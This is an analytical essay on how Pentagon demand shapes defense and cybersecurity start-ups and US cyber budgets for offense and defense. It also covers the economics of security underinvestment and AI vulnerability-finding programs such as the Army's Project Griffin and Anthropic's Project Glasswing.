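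Smack announced $32 million in funding in March 2026, just after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic. The dispute was good publicity for Smack, but investors usually take weeks or months to negotiate a round of that size, so they had probably decided before the dispute reached that point. DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reports that Special Operations Command signed an other transaction agreement with Smack in October worth up to $7.5 million, after prototype contracts with the Marines, Air Force and Navy. Markoff expects several services to move to production within months, but none has announced a production contract. General models have also been improving quickly at planning, so Smack's advantage may be mostly that its software works offline and its staff know the customer.

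Jason Rathje, who co-wrote the Air Force study of open topics, now runs the public-sector business of webAI. He told Washington Technology that military organizations want control over the model, the data and the computers it runs on. Sherman Williams, an investor in military start-ups, said he sees "strong pull signals" from Special Operations Command and the Indo-Pacific Command. Both men have a commercial interest in military demand.

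### Endgame and the market for offensive tools

Twenty calls itself America's first venture-backed cyber warfare start-up, but Endgame has a good claim to have come earlier. Hackers from Internet Security Systems, a defensive firm that IBM bought for $1.3 billion, started Endgame in 2008. Bessemer Venture Partners and other funds invested about $29 million in it in 2010. At the time, its business included selling the NSA and other agencies zero-day exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about.

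Endgame's founder stepped down as chief executive in 2012 after embarrassing disclosures about the company, according to *The Mercenaries* (2014). Nate Fick, a former Marine officer, took over at the end of that year and moved the company out of the exploit trade. Its new software finds intruders on an organization's computers and helps staff remove them.

No public evidence suggests that the government had cut its orders for exploits. Fick told Greenberg (2014) that exploits were "a crummy business to be in" and that commercial sense, concern for the company's reputation and his own feelings had all been reasons to leave it. The commercial reason is plausible. A secret budget leaked by Edward Snowden and reported in the *Washington Post* gave the NSA $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities in 2013. Other agencies bought them too, but that sum is small compared with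 the market for the software Endgame turned to. The research firm Gartner put that market at nearly $500 million in 2016, within a $74 billion cybersecurity industry.

Even so, the Pentagon remained an important customer. Fick told Erwin (2015) that early government customers were valuable to a security company because "no other customer has tougher problems". The Air Force began a $1.5 million trial of the defensive product at the end of 2015, and in December 2016 it signed an $18.8 million contract for its cyber protection teams. *U.S. Air Force Inks $19 Million Cybersecurity Deal* (Hackett, 2016) quotes analysts who knew of no larger deal in that part of the market.

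Endgame's annual recurring revenue was $3.6 million in 2016, according to investor materials quoted in *The ESTC Endgame Acquisition*, a post on an investors' forum. The Air Force contract was worth more than five times that amount. By 2018 annual recurring revenue had reached $21.8 million. The Air Force probably did a lot to establish the defensive product, but it was one customer in a market with some 30 competing vendors and thousands of possible buyers. In 2019 Elastic, a search-software company, agreed to buy Endgame for $234 million. Twenty's latest valuation is about five times that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a venture valuation is based on the price of a small stake in a company with hopes of growth, and Elastic bought all of a company with a sales record.

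### Fairchild and the first integrated circuits

Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in California in 1957, relied on military customers to get started. It sold its first transistors for a planned bomber's computer, and later supplied integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip, for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer. But it limited military funding for its research. Robert Noyce, one of the founders, estimated that the Pentagon never paid for more than 4 percent of the company's research budget, according to the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022). Noyce doubted that military officers were qualified to direct the research.

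This choice was unusual because the government dominated the market at the time. The economist John Tilton compiled the sales figures below in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Total US sales ($ million) | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
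| 1962 | $50.00 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 1963 | $31.60 | 16 | 94% | 15 |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 41 | 85% | 35 |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 79 | 72% | 57 |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 148 | 53% | 78 |
| 1967 | $3.32 | 228 | 43% | 98 |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 312 | 37% | 115 |

The government's share of the chip market fell by almost two thirds even though its purchases grew nearly thirtyfold. Missile and space programs bought chips when nobody else would pay $50 for one. Manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and computer companies then became customers. Fairchild sought civilian customers early. Miller describes Noyce cutting the price of some chips from about $20 to $2 in the mid-1960s, sometimes selling below cost to attract them.

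Fairchild's restraint in taking government research money may have kept its engineers on products that civilians would want, but the evidence for this is thin. A wealthy parent company had paid for its start, so it needed that money less than most firms did. Texas Instruments pursued missile contracts eagerly, and it too became a leading supplier of civilian chips, so the growth of the civilian market seems to have mattered more than either firm's policy.

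Offensive cyber tools are unlikely to follow this path. Lower prices can bring in new customers only if the law lets them use the product, so the start-up Twenty cannot outgrow its dependence on governments as chip makers did.

### Rebellion Defense

Chris Lynch, who had run a Pentagon software team, co-founded Rebellion Defense in 2019 to make AI software for the military and intelligence agencies. Its backers included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2021 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, a valuation that the start-up Twenty reached in 2026. Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington's most connected military tech startup* (December 2022) described Rebellion as "falling short".

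Rebellion had assembled a team to build a tool that would warn commanders of battlefield threats, and its leaders told staff that a Pentagon contract worth tens of millions of dollars was nearly certain. In March 2023 Lynch told them it had fallen through. The company laid off about 90 people, many of them recent hires. By September Lynch had left and the British office had closed. *Military AI Startup Rebellion Defense*, a summary of a press investigation, puts the company's publicly disclosed contracts for 2022 and 2023 at $7.2 million. Lynch had forecast $50 million to almost $100 million in contracts for 2023, but insiders put the real figure at about $20 million.

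Many of Rebellion's agreements with agencies were free trials that the agencies let lapse, according to Best of AI, another summary of the investigation. Its main product, Nova, which tested military networks for weaknesses, was never widely adopted. A free trial costs an agency almost nothing, so investors who treated trials as evidence of demand would have greatly overestimated Rebellion's chances.

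Rebellion's explanation was that the contract had never been awarded to anyone, which it called typical of what start-ups face at the Pentagon. Former employees blamed management and the lack of a finished product. Both accounts could be true. A better-run company might have survived the delay, and a company with civilian customers would have had some revenue while it waited. Rebellion still exists and has had a new chief executive since January 2024. After Lynch left in 2023, an anonymous investor said that annual contract value had grown by half that year and that the company had enough money for several years. In 2026 TrueUp's *Rebellion Defense* listed 40 employees, no new funding since 2021 and an estimated value 57 percent below the peak.

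A military start-up can also lose its market because the Pentagon picks a different kind of supplier. Ask Sage built a platform that gave military users access to several AI models with the necessary security approvals, and it powered an Army service under a contract worth up to $49 million. BigBear.ai, a larger contractor, agreed to buy Ask Sage in late 2025. Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* raises the possibility that the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI undercut the purchase. Hunterbrook is linked to a fund that trades on its reporting, so its judgments of companies deserve some caution, but any start-up that sells access to other companies' models faces this risk.

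### Why these histories can mislead

If 50 start-ups redesign their products for the Pentagon and five become large, journalists will write about those five, and in each account a redesign will come before the growth. Most of the other 45 will leave no record beyond a few small contracts. Rebellion's failure is known mainly because it had famous investors. Rankings do not help much in identifying failures, since Rebellion placed 71st on the Silicon Valley Defense Group's list of leading national-security start-ups in 2023, the same year it laid off staff.

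Most of the evidence about why start-ups changed course comes from their founders and investors. A founder who closes a losing business will tend to call it a decision to focus on better customers, and one who leaves a business with a bad reputation may give conscience more weight than it had. Bry and Fick could both be telling the truth, but both had a commercial interest in the reasons they gave. Twenty's claim to be the first of its kind is a small example of a company simplifying its history in its own favor.

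The order of events is better evidence of why start-ups changed course than the explanations given. Endgame stopped selling exploits about three years before the Air Force tried its defensive software, so the Air Force's order cannot have caused the change. Skydio received prototype money from the Army before it made its first military drone, so that money may have influenced its decision. Twenty's founders acted before any contract existed, but because they expected contracts. Dates alone cannot show whether a founder read the Pentagon's intentions correctly or would have built the same thing anyway.

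For these reasons, the Air Force comparison of near-winners and near-losers is stronger evidence than any of these stories that the military influences what companies build. The stories add detail about how that influence works, particularly how much larger the venture money is than the contracts that attracted it.

### Venture funding for weapons and for security software

Funding totals include companies that get no press coverage. Venture-backed military start-ups in the US and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024, according to an estimate in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026). Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) gives $9.6 billion for all of 2025 and $14.6 billion for the first five months of 2026, a monthly rate more than three and a half times as high.

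A handful of companies account for much of this funding, among them Anduril and Shield AI, which makes self-flying military aircraft. Shield AI raised another $2.5 billion in November 2026, and its *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026) puts Shield AI's valuation at $28.8 billion. Echodyne makes radar, which can help protect a base from drones or guide an attack, so funding totals for military technology do not divide neatly into offense and defense.

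Until recently, cybersecurity start-ups raised more than military ones. For 2024, Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted about $11.6 billion for cybersecurity, and the recruiting firm Pinpoint Search Group counted about $9.5 billion. Military start-ups in the US and Europe raised less than $4 billion that year. The comparison is rough, since the trackers cover different countries and define their categories differently. The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* observes that the cybersecurity industry overwhelmingly sells defensive products, so nearly all of its funding went to them.

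None of these trackers publishes a separate total for offensive cyber companies. Twenty raised $168 million over about two years, less than 2 percent of the cybersecurity funding Pinpoint counted in 2024 alone. Axios described Twenty's success as rare because some investors prefer weapons that explode or can be displayed at conferences. So far, military demand has drawn venture capital mostly toward drones and other hardware, with little sign that it has taken money from security software.

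Those totals are less informative about who the software is for. Investors back products for customers with security budgets, such as banks and large companies. Rural hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used free software may need protection just as badly but have almost no money for it.

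## What US budgets spend on cyber offense and defense

Venture investors back products they expect customers to buy, and the federal government publishes its buying plans every year, at least in outline. The Pentagon divides its cyber budget into three categories: cybersecurity, which covers protecting its own networks, weapons and suppliers; cyberspace operations, which include breaking into foreign networks; and a much smaller research budget that supports both.

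The table shows what the Pentagon asked for. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) gives the 2026 figures, and MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported the 2027 figures from a House hearing.

| Category | 2026 request | 2027 request | Growth | Share of 2026 total | Share of 2027 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $9.1 billion | $12.1 billion | 33% | 60% | 59% |
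| Cyberspace operations | $5.4 billion | $7.7 billion | 43% | 36% | 38% |
| Cyber research and development | $612 million | $633 million | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Total | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion | 36% | 100% | 100% |

Operations grew by the largest percentage, but cybersecurity gained more money, $3.0 billion compared with $2.3 billion for operations. Research barely kept up with inflation. The overall increase is unusually large, since the 2026 request was only 4.1 percent above the $14.5 billion requested for 2025.

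All of these figures are requests, which Congress can change. MeriTalk describes the $15.1 billion as part of the 2026 defense budget, but it is the amount the Pentagon requested. The growth rates therefore measure a change in the administration's plans, and actual spending may differ considerably.

About two thirds of the increase in operations would go to Cyber Command, the military's main organization for cyber missions. Its part of the operations request rises 58 percent, from about $2.6 billion to $4.1 billion. The other military organizations that run or support cyber missions, including the National Security Agency, would together get 29 percent more. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told the House hearing that Cyber Command's plan emphasizes deeper skills over a larger force. Representative Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, questioned whether even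 this request matched the urgency of the threat.

### What the operations money pays for

The operations category covers more than offense. The Congressional Research Service lists training, the development of new tools, and both offensive and defensive missions under it, along with "hunt forward" operations, in which American teams search other countries' networks for intruders. The 2026 budget request includes $62.5 million for a Cyber Command program that would buy sensors and portable kits for this kind of work. Part of the program would protect networks in the Pacific, starting with Guam.

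The published figures do not divide operations into offense and defense, and secrecy makes the split hard for outsiders to estimate. The Pentagon sends Congress the details of some cyber programs in a classified annex but counts their cost in the public totals, so secrecy mostly hides what the money buys rather than the amount. Some hacking for intelligence purposes may fall outside those totals, because the intelligence agencies have a separate budget. In 2013, that budget included $25.1 million for the National Security Agency to buy software vulnerabilities.

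The cybersecurity category is easier to interpret because its work is defensive, although some of it protects offensive weapons. It includes updating the codes that protect military communications, securing the software inside weapons, running a certification program for suppliers, and moving to "zero trust" networks, which check every user and device on the assumption that intruders are already inside. Much of the $12.1 billion for cybersecurity goes to running existing systems rather than to new defensive tools.

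The research category covers tools for both protection and operations, again without a published split. It also leaves out some development work, because Cyber Command requests its own research money in other parts of the budget.

### Why published totals disagree

News reports often give cyber figures far above or below the ones in the table. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) reports that the final 2026 authorization bill would give Cyber Command about $73 million for cyber missions, $314 million to run its headquarters and roughly $30 million for unnamed activities. These total about $417 million, less than a sixth of the $2.6 billion that the Congressional Research Service reports for the command that year.

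Both figures can be right. Both sources give $314 million as the cost of the headquarters, but the larger total also includes $1.3 billion for the Cyber Mission Force (the teams that carry out the command's missions) and other money that the bill evidently lists elsewhere. The whole operations budget is more than 70 times the $73 million figure.

Other totals are too high because they count things that are only partly cyber. Defense One's *Pentagon gets millions for cyber in GOP reconciliation act* (2025) reports $2.2 billion for the upkeep of the Coast Guard's cyber assets. But U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1* provides that sum for maintaining aircraft, cutters and shore facilities, along with "command, control, communication, computer, and cyber assets". Ships and aircraft probably take most of the money. The Coast Guard is also part of the Department of Homeland Security, so its money would not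 appear in the Pentagon's cyber budget.

The line between cybersecurity and ordinary computing is also unclear. For 2025 the Pentagon requested $49.6 billion for information technology outside its cyber categories. Replacing an old computer system can remove more weaknesses than buying a security product, but the cost counts as information technology. The Congressional Research Service adds that AI programs without "cyber" in their names may or may not belong in the cyber total.

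### The 2025 reconciliation law

Sources disagree most widely about the reconciliation law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. CyberScoop (2025) reports that it provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations by Indo-Pacific Command, which is responsible for US forces in a region that includes China, while Defense One reports $1 million for the same item.

The correct figure for offensive cyber operations is $1 billion. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) published a draft on June 25 that includes "$1,000,000,000 for offensive cyber operations". Six days later, the Senate passed a closely similar text, which became law.

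The totals confirm that this item survived. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), the section containing it came to $12,655 million in both the June 25 draft and the final law. The draft's other items in that section add up to $11,654.6 million. Then

$11,654.6 million + $1,000 million = $12,654.6 million,

which rounds to the official total. With $1 million for offensive operations, the section would fall almost a billion dollars short. The Defense One figure is most likely a slip between "million" and "billion", in the same article that described the Coast Guard's maintenance money as cyber upkeep.

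The item is also less tied to the Pacific than the news reports suggest. Its section is titled as improving Indo-Pacific Command's capabilities, but the money goes to the defense secretary, and the same section pays for surveillance by Africa Command and for a military spaceplane. The Pentagon has until September 30, 2029 to commit the money. Spread evenly over that period, it comes to about $235 million a year, roughly 4 percent of the 2026 operations request.

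Even so, $1 billion labeled for offense is a strong signal to companies such as Twenty, whose largest published award is worth up to $12.6 million. The law's clearest item for defensive research is far smaller, at $20 million for DARPA's cybersecurity programs. Another $90 million covers cybersecurity help for small contractors, but that money must also pay for mentoring and procurement advice.

Comparing only these items would exaggerate the tilt towards offense. An early June draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee included $1.685 billion to modernize military cryptography, which the Pentagon classifies as cybersecurity. Congress changed the total for that part of the bill before passing it, so the final amount may differ. CyberScoop calls the $1 billion for offense the law's largest cyber item, so either the cryptography money shrank or CyberScoop did not count it.

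People outside the government cannot easily trace the $1 billion to particular programs. Appropriations laws normally come with a document that matches each sum to budget lines, but the law that provided this money did not. Congress also dropped a requirement for the Pentagon to report its plans line by line, after the Senate parliamentarian reportedly advised that parts of the requirement broke the rules for reconciliation bills.

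### Civilian agencies

The Pentagon's cybersecurity budget mostly protects the Pentagon and its suppliers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the main federal agency for helping everyone else. It helps civilian agencies secure their networks and gives advice and warnings to the operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals.

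The administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting $707 million from CISA. That is more than the Pentagon's request for cyber research and about a quarter of CISA's budget, which had been near $3 billion. The $707 million counts only proposed reductions, so the net loss would be smaller if the budget also added money elsewhere in the agency. The Pentagon's proposed $3.0 billion increase for cybersecurity is more than four times the CISA cut, but hardly any of it would replace what CISA does for city water utilities.

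Congress has resisted such cuts before. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting CISA by $491 million, and House appropriators responded with a bill that cut about $135 million. But Democrats criticized the 2025 reconciliation law for doing nothing to protect the agency's funds, according to CyberScoop. CISA's money comes through the homeland security appropriations bill, so the larger defense bill will not settle its 2027 budget.

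Other civilian agencies also spend heavily on protecting themselves. President Biden's last budget asked for about $13 billion for cybersecurity across the civilian agencies in 2025, nearly as much as the $14.5 billion the Pentagon requested that year for all its cyber activities, including offensive ones.

### The 2027 request and the Senate's bill

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets out a $1.45 trillion request, of which $1.1 trillion would come through the yearly spending bills. The other $350 billion would be mandatory funding, which in practice requires another reconciliation law and which Congress may never provide.

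The mandatory part includes $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy. Of this, $53.6 billion is for drones and $46 billion is for AI infrastructure, meaning data centers and smaller computing units for forces in the field. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", which the overview describes only as accelerating disruptive capabilities, with the details classified. The remaining $500 million is for projects that apply AI to cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

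Despite its aggressive name, the "Drone Dominance" program includes $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites against enemy drones, about 27 percent of its total. The largest item, $16.9 billion, would buy uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles.

Senate appropriators rejected this way of funding the military when they released their own bill in November 2026, about seven weeks into the fiscal year. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, they moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into regular appropriations. The largest part was for long-term missile contracts. They also moved $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield over the United States, which was a little over half of the mandatory request for it.

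The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the bill at $1,072.7 billion, only $25 million below the request for the same activities. The committee says it added $92 billion in critical areas, so it must have cut about as much from other parts of the request. The areas it names include munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding, but not cyber.

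The two plans differ widely on AI and drones. The summary lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including $3 billion for a Pentagon group that develops autonomous systems and $2 billion for a task force that counters drones. The mandatory request for drones was more than eight times that total. The comparison is inexact because the regular request also included drone money, but it shows how much of the plan depends on a second law.

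The committee argues mainly for predictable funding, which matters to firms that invest before they have a contract. It says that paying for long-term purchases with one-time money "undercuts exactly the stable signals the Department must send" to encourage private investment in research and factories. Suppose a supplier must spend $60 million to develop a product that earns a margin of $20 million a year. It needs three years of orders to break even, so if the money lasts only two years, it loses $20 million. A cautious supplier would wait to invest until the regular budget included a third year of funding.

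The committee adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 law's money almost a year after it passed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the law allows more than four years to commit it. Appropriators also have an interest in the outcome, because the armed services committees wrote the defense part of the 2025 law and appropriators do not control money provided that way.

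About $281 billion of the mandatory request still has no funding source. The administration could try to pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Reconciliation needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the bill must pass both chambers, and in November Defense One was already discussing which of the administration's projects a Democratic Congress might cancel. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that the Republican-led committee said relying on reconciliation "threatens" the missile shield. A second law on the scale the Pentagon wants therefore seems unlikely. The Senate bill is only a committee's proposal, so its amounts could also change before they become law.

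### The balance between offense and defense

The Pentagon plans to spend more on cyber defense than on cyber offense. Its 2027 request for cybersecurity is 1.6 times its request for cyber operations, so defense would get more even if all operations were offensive. If half of operations were defensive, the Pentagon would be asking for about $16 billion for defense and $3.9 billion for offense, a ratio of four to one. Including civilian agencies' spending would raise the ratio.

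It is much harder to tell whether the balance is shifting. The operations category grew faster than cybersecurity, which fits a move towards offense. But if offense made up half of operations in 2026 and 35 percent in 2027, offensive spending would be $2.7 billion in both years, and all of the growth would be defensive. The $1 billion in the 2025 law and the administration's public enthusiasm for offense make this unlikely, but it is still consistent with the published totals.

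The ratio is also a poor measure of how much military money influences what companies build, because the Pentagon is one of many buyers of defensive tools but one of very few lawful buyers of offensive ones. An extra $100 million would be a small sum for a large security company, but about eight times Twenty's largest published award. Whether the larger defensive budget is large enough depends on how much harm better protection would prevent.

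### What the budgets show about AI

The budget figures are least informative about AI, which few lines mention directly. One that does is Cyber Command's AI request, which reportedly rose from $5 million for 2026 to $138 million for 2027, nearly 28 times as much. That growth rate is misleading because the 2025 reconciliation law had already provided $250 million for the command's AI work. The 2027 request would still be only about 3 percent of the command's $4.1 billion budget.

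The budget line also does not show whether AI would help offense or defense. The Congressional Research Service lists six areas for Cyber Command's AI work, including vulnerabilities and exploits, and the security and monitoring of networks. The Pentagon could use a model that finds a flaw in widely used software to repair its own systems or to break into someone else's, and the budget entry would be the same either way.

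The overview also does not divide the $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure by use, and the same computers could guide drones, sort maintenance records or search for intruders. The request is more than six times what the whole federal government obligated for AI in the latest annual count. If Congress funded it, the Pentagon could become a much larger customer for computing power. The request includes a "strategic training core", so the Pentagon may want to train its own models.

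Much of the AI that the Pentagon uses for cyber work may never be labeled as AI in the budget. Security companies add AI to products the Pentagon already buys, so a better detection system can arrive in a routine license renewal. Companies also develop cyber capabilities with commercial money, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If the National Security Agency uses such a model, the cost could appear as a software subscription, part of a contractor's bill, or only in a classified annex.

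## Why defensive tools may be undersupplied

The Pentagon asks for more money for cyber defense than for offense, and civilian organizations buy far more protection than the Pentagon does. They may still be spending too little, because one more dollar spent on defense might prevent several dollars of damage.

Underinvestment in security means spending so little that another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of loss, counting everyone's losses and not only the buyer's. The size of a budget alone therefore doesn't show whether a buyer is underinvesting. Buyers may spend too little because the losses fall on other people, because they can't tell a good product from a bad one, or because they have no money.

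### How much one organization should spend

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published what became the standard model of security spending. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, explain it with little mathematics. An organization has a probability v of suffering a breach that would cost it L, so its expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the probability to s(z, v). Each further dollar helps less than the one before, and no amount of money brings the risk all the way to zero. The expected gain is

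[v − s(z, v)]L − z,

and the organization should keep spending until the last dollar cuts its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Take an invented hospital with a 40 percent chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million. Its expected loss is $4 million. If spending z million dollars cuts the chance to 0.4/(1 + z), the hospital's expected loss and its security bill together come to

4/(1 + z) + z.

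The hospital's total cost, counting both losses and spending, is $4 million if it spends nothing, $3 million if it spends $1 million, and $3.33 million if it spends $2 million. The best budget is $1 million, where one more dollar of spending reduces losses by one dollar. In the formula, that is where 4/(1 + z)² equals 1, with z as spending in millions of dollars.

Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of breach functions, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. For the hospital, that limit is $1.47 million. Because this is a maximum, a firm that spends exactly 37 percent may well be spending too much. The limit exists because the first dollars prevent the most damage, and long before the budget approaches the expected loss, an additional dollar prevents only a dollar of loss.

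Later mathematicians extended the rule to many other breach functions, and others found functions for which it fails. It can fail when protection has no effect below a certain level of spending. If a $3 million upgrade eliminated the hospital's $4 million expected loss and anything cheaper did nothing, the hospital should buy the upgrade, even though it costs 75 percent of the expected loss.

### Losses that fall on others

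The hospital's calculation leaves out losses to its patients, whose records may be sold, and to the neighboring hospitals that take its ambulances. Suppose a breach costs these others $12.5 million, bringing the total loss to $22.5 million and the expected loss to $9 million. The best budget for society, z in millions of dollars, is where 9/(1 + z)² equals 1. That is $2 million, twice what the hospital would choose. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling also rises, to 37 percent of $9 million, or about $3.3 million.

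The budget that is best for the hospital itself is $1 million. The next dollar would prevent $2.25 of loss, but only $1 of that loss would fall on the hospital. A second million would prevent $1.5 million of losses in total but only $667,000 of the hospital's own, so its managers are right, from their own point of view, not to spend it. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) calls such underinvestment "rational".

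Spillovers can also lead to too much spending. An attacker who wants money from any one of ten banks will skip the best protected, so a bank's security spending works partly by diverting attacks to its competitors. All ten may then spend more than they would if they decided together. Organizations are more likely to underinvest against attacks that spread from one victim to the next, because protecting one organization also protects those connected to it.

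It is hard to say how large the shortfall is in practice. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) notes that Target, JPMorgan Chase and Sony raised their security spending only after serious breaches, and takes this as a sign that firms spend less than their own interests justify. But a firm may also overreact to a breach, and three famous victims are a poor sample of all firms.

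### Buyers who cannot judge quality

A company can count the sales of a new product, but it has to estimate the savings from better security. Gordon and colleagues observe that nobody can see the cost of a prevented breach, even afterwards. Investors also reward revenue growth, which gives executives another reason to prefer new products to security projects.

The same uncertainty affects which security products survive. Suppose a good tool costs $200,000 a year to supply and prevents $300,000 of losses, while a weak one costs $40,000 and prevents $50,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart and know only that half the tools on sale are good, so they will pay at most the average value of $175,000. The good supplier loses money at that price and leaves the market. Buyers then correctly expect a weak tool and pay at most $50,000, though they would have paid $250,000 for a tool they knew was good.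 The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 using the example of used cars.

Real buyers know more than these hypothetical ones. Large buyers can run trials, as the Air Force did for about a year before placing its big order with Endgame, and smaller buyers can copy their choices. A demanding military buyer can therefore help the civilian market, because its order is evidence of quality that a small hospital could not afford to gather. This helps only with products that suit both the military and the hospital.

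### Organizations too poor to buy

Some organizations cannot afford more protection even when it would save them more than it costs. If the hypothetical hospital has only $300,000 for security, the next dollar would prevent $5.33 of loss, including $2.37 of its own. A business would normally borrow to make such an investment, but lenders want to see revenue that will repay the loan, and preventing a breach doesn't generate revenue.

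Defenders may also lack the people to fix flaws. Volunteers maintain much of the free software inside commercial products, and a free tool that lists flaws gives them more work. Anthropic's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*, described maintainers so short of time that some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

### What a military buyer adds

None of these three causes depends on the Pentagon. In the earlier example of a firm choosing between two tools, the defensive tool for hospitals and utilities lost $8 million on average, so the firm would have built neither tool if the Pentagon had not offered to buy the offensive one.

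A military buyer does displace a defensive tool when that tool would have made a modest profit. If the margin on the hospital tool were $40 million instead of $20 million, its expected profit would be $4 million. A firm with one team of engineers would still choose the offensive tool, which has an expected profit of $10 million. Another firm could then build the hospital tool, unless the few people able to build it were already working on offense. The venture figures show little sign of this happening on a large scale, since security software still attracts far more money than offensive start-ups.

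The government can also reduce protection directly. An agency that buys knowledge of a software flaw to exploit it has a reason not to tell the software's maker. While the agency keeps the flaw secret, everyone who runs the software stays exposed. Officials review which flaws to disclose, but outsiders cannot see most of the decisions.

The Pentagon protects its own networks and suppliers, and its influence comes mostly from whom that leaves out. It has some interest in civilian infrastructure because bases depend on local water and power, but Congress does not judge the Army on whether a county hospital can withstand an attack. Government reports often repeat an estimate that private firms own about 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure, though Gordon and colleagues note that nobody knows the exact figure.

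### The commercial market and Project Griffin

The best reason to doubt that defensive tools are undersupplied is the size of the security industry, where firms that sell protection to banks do not need a military customer. The research firm IDC estimated that the industry's sales had already reached about $74 billion a year in 2016, roughly six times what the Pentagon requested for cybersecurity for 2027.

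An Army pilot called Project Griffin shows that many of these firms now offer AI. In August 2026 the Army asked for software agents that would read data from its network sensors and respond to intruders faster than human analysts can. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports that officials wanted a complete record of the agents' actions, a way to reverse them, and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds. They also worried about the cost of running the models and about attackers taking over the agents.

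The Army narrowed more than 100 submissions to ten companies and then two, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). It chose Amazon Web Services and the technology integrator World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, as Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.

With 100 entrants and an average award of $1.3 million, each entrant could expect about $26,000 on average, too little to justify developing a new product. The entrants must have already had a product or hoped for much larger orders later. Either way, a buyer with money and a clear requirement easily found suppliers, which is evidence against a general shortage of defensive AI.

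The Army's example is less informative about buyers without money. Much of what the Army asked for would suit a hospital, and the agents act through commercial products such as Microsoft Defender, so the winners could sell something similar to civilians. The published accounts mention no requirement that they do so. Army Cyber Command has also built its own defensive agents since April, which it shares with other military cyber organizations.

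### Project Glasswing

Commercial money has also paid for defensive work on software with no single owner. Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, most of them makers or operators of widely used software. It later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate program for security professionals and set up three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

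In the first month, the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version when it used an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and inspect. The May figures below come from its update and a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

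| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported and not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number waiting for a patch tripled because flaws were reported faster than maintainers could fix them. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for them. This leaves volunteers to sort real flaws from false ones.

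Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is much less impressed. He counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 1,654 duplicates, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The gap between 217 and 629 probably comes from labeling, since the ledger hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, and a maintainer may have shipped a fix by then. Garrity's other point is harder to answer. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of the findings its outside reviewers checked were real, but that figure includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainer will never fix.

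Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and another six were real but minor. One heavily inspected project is not a fair test of the program, but it shows how much work an unchecked report can create for the person who receives it.

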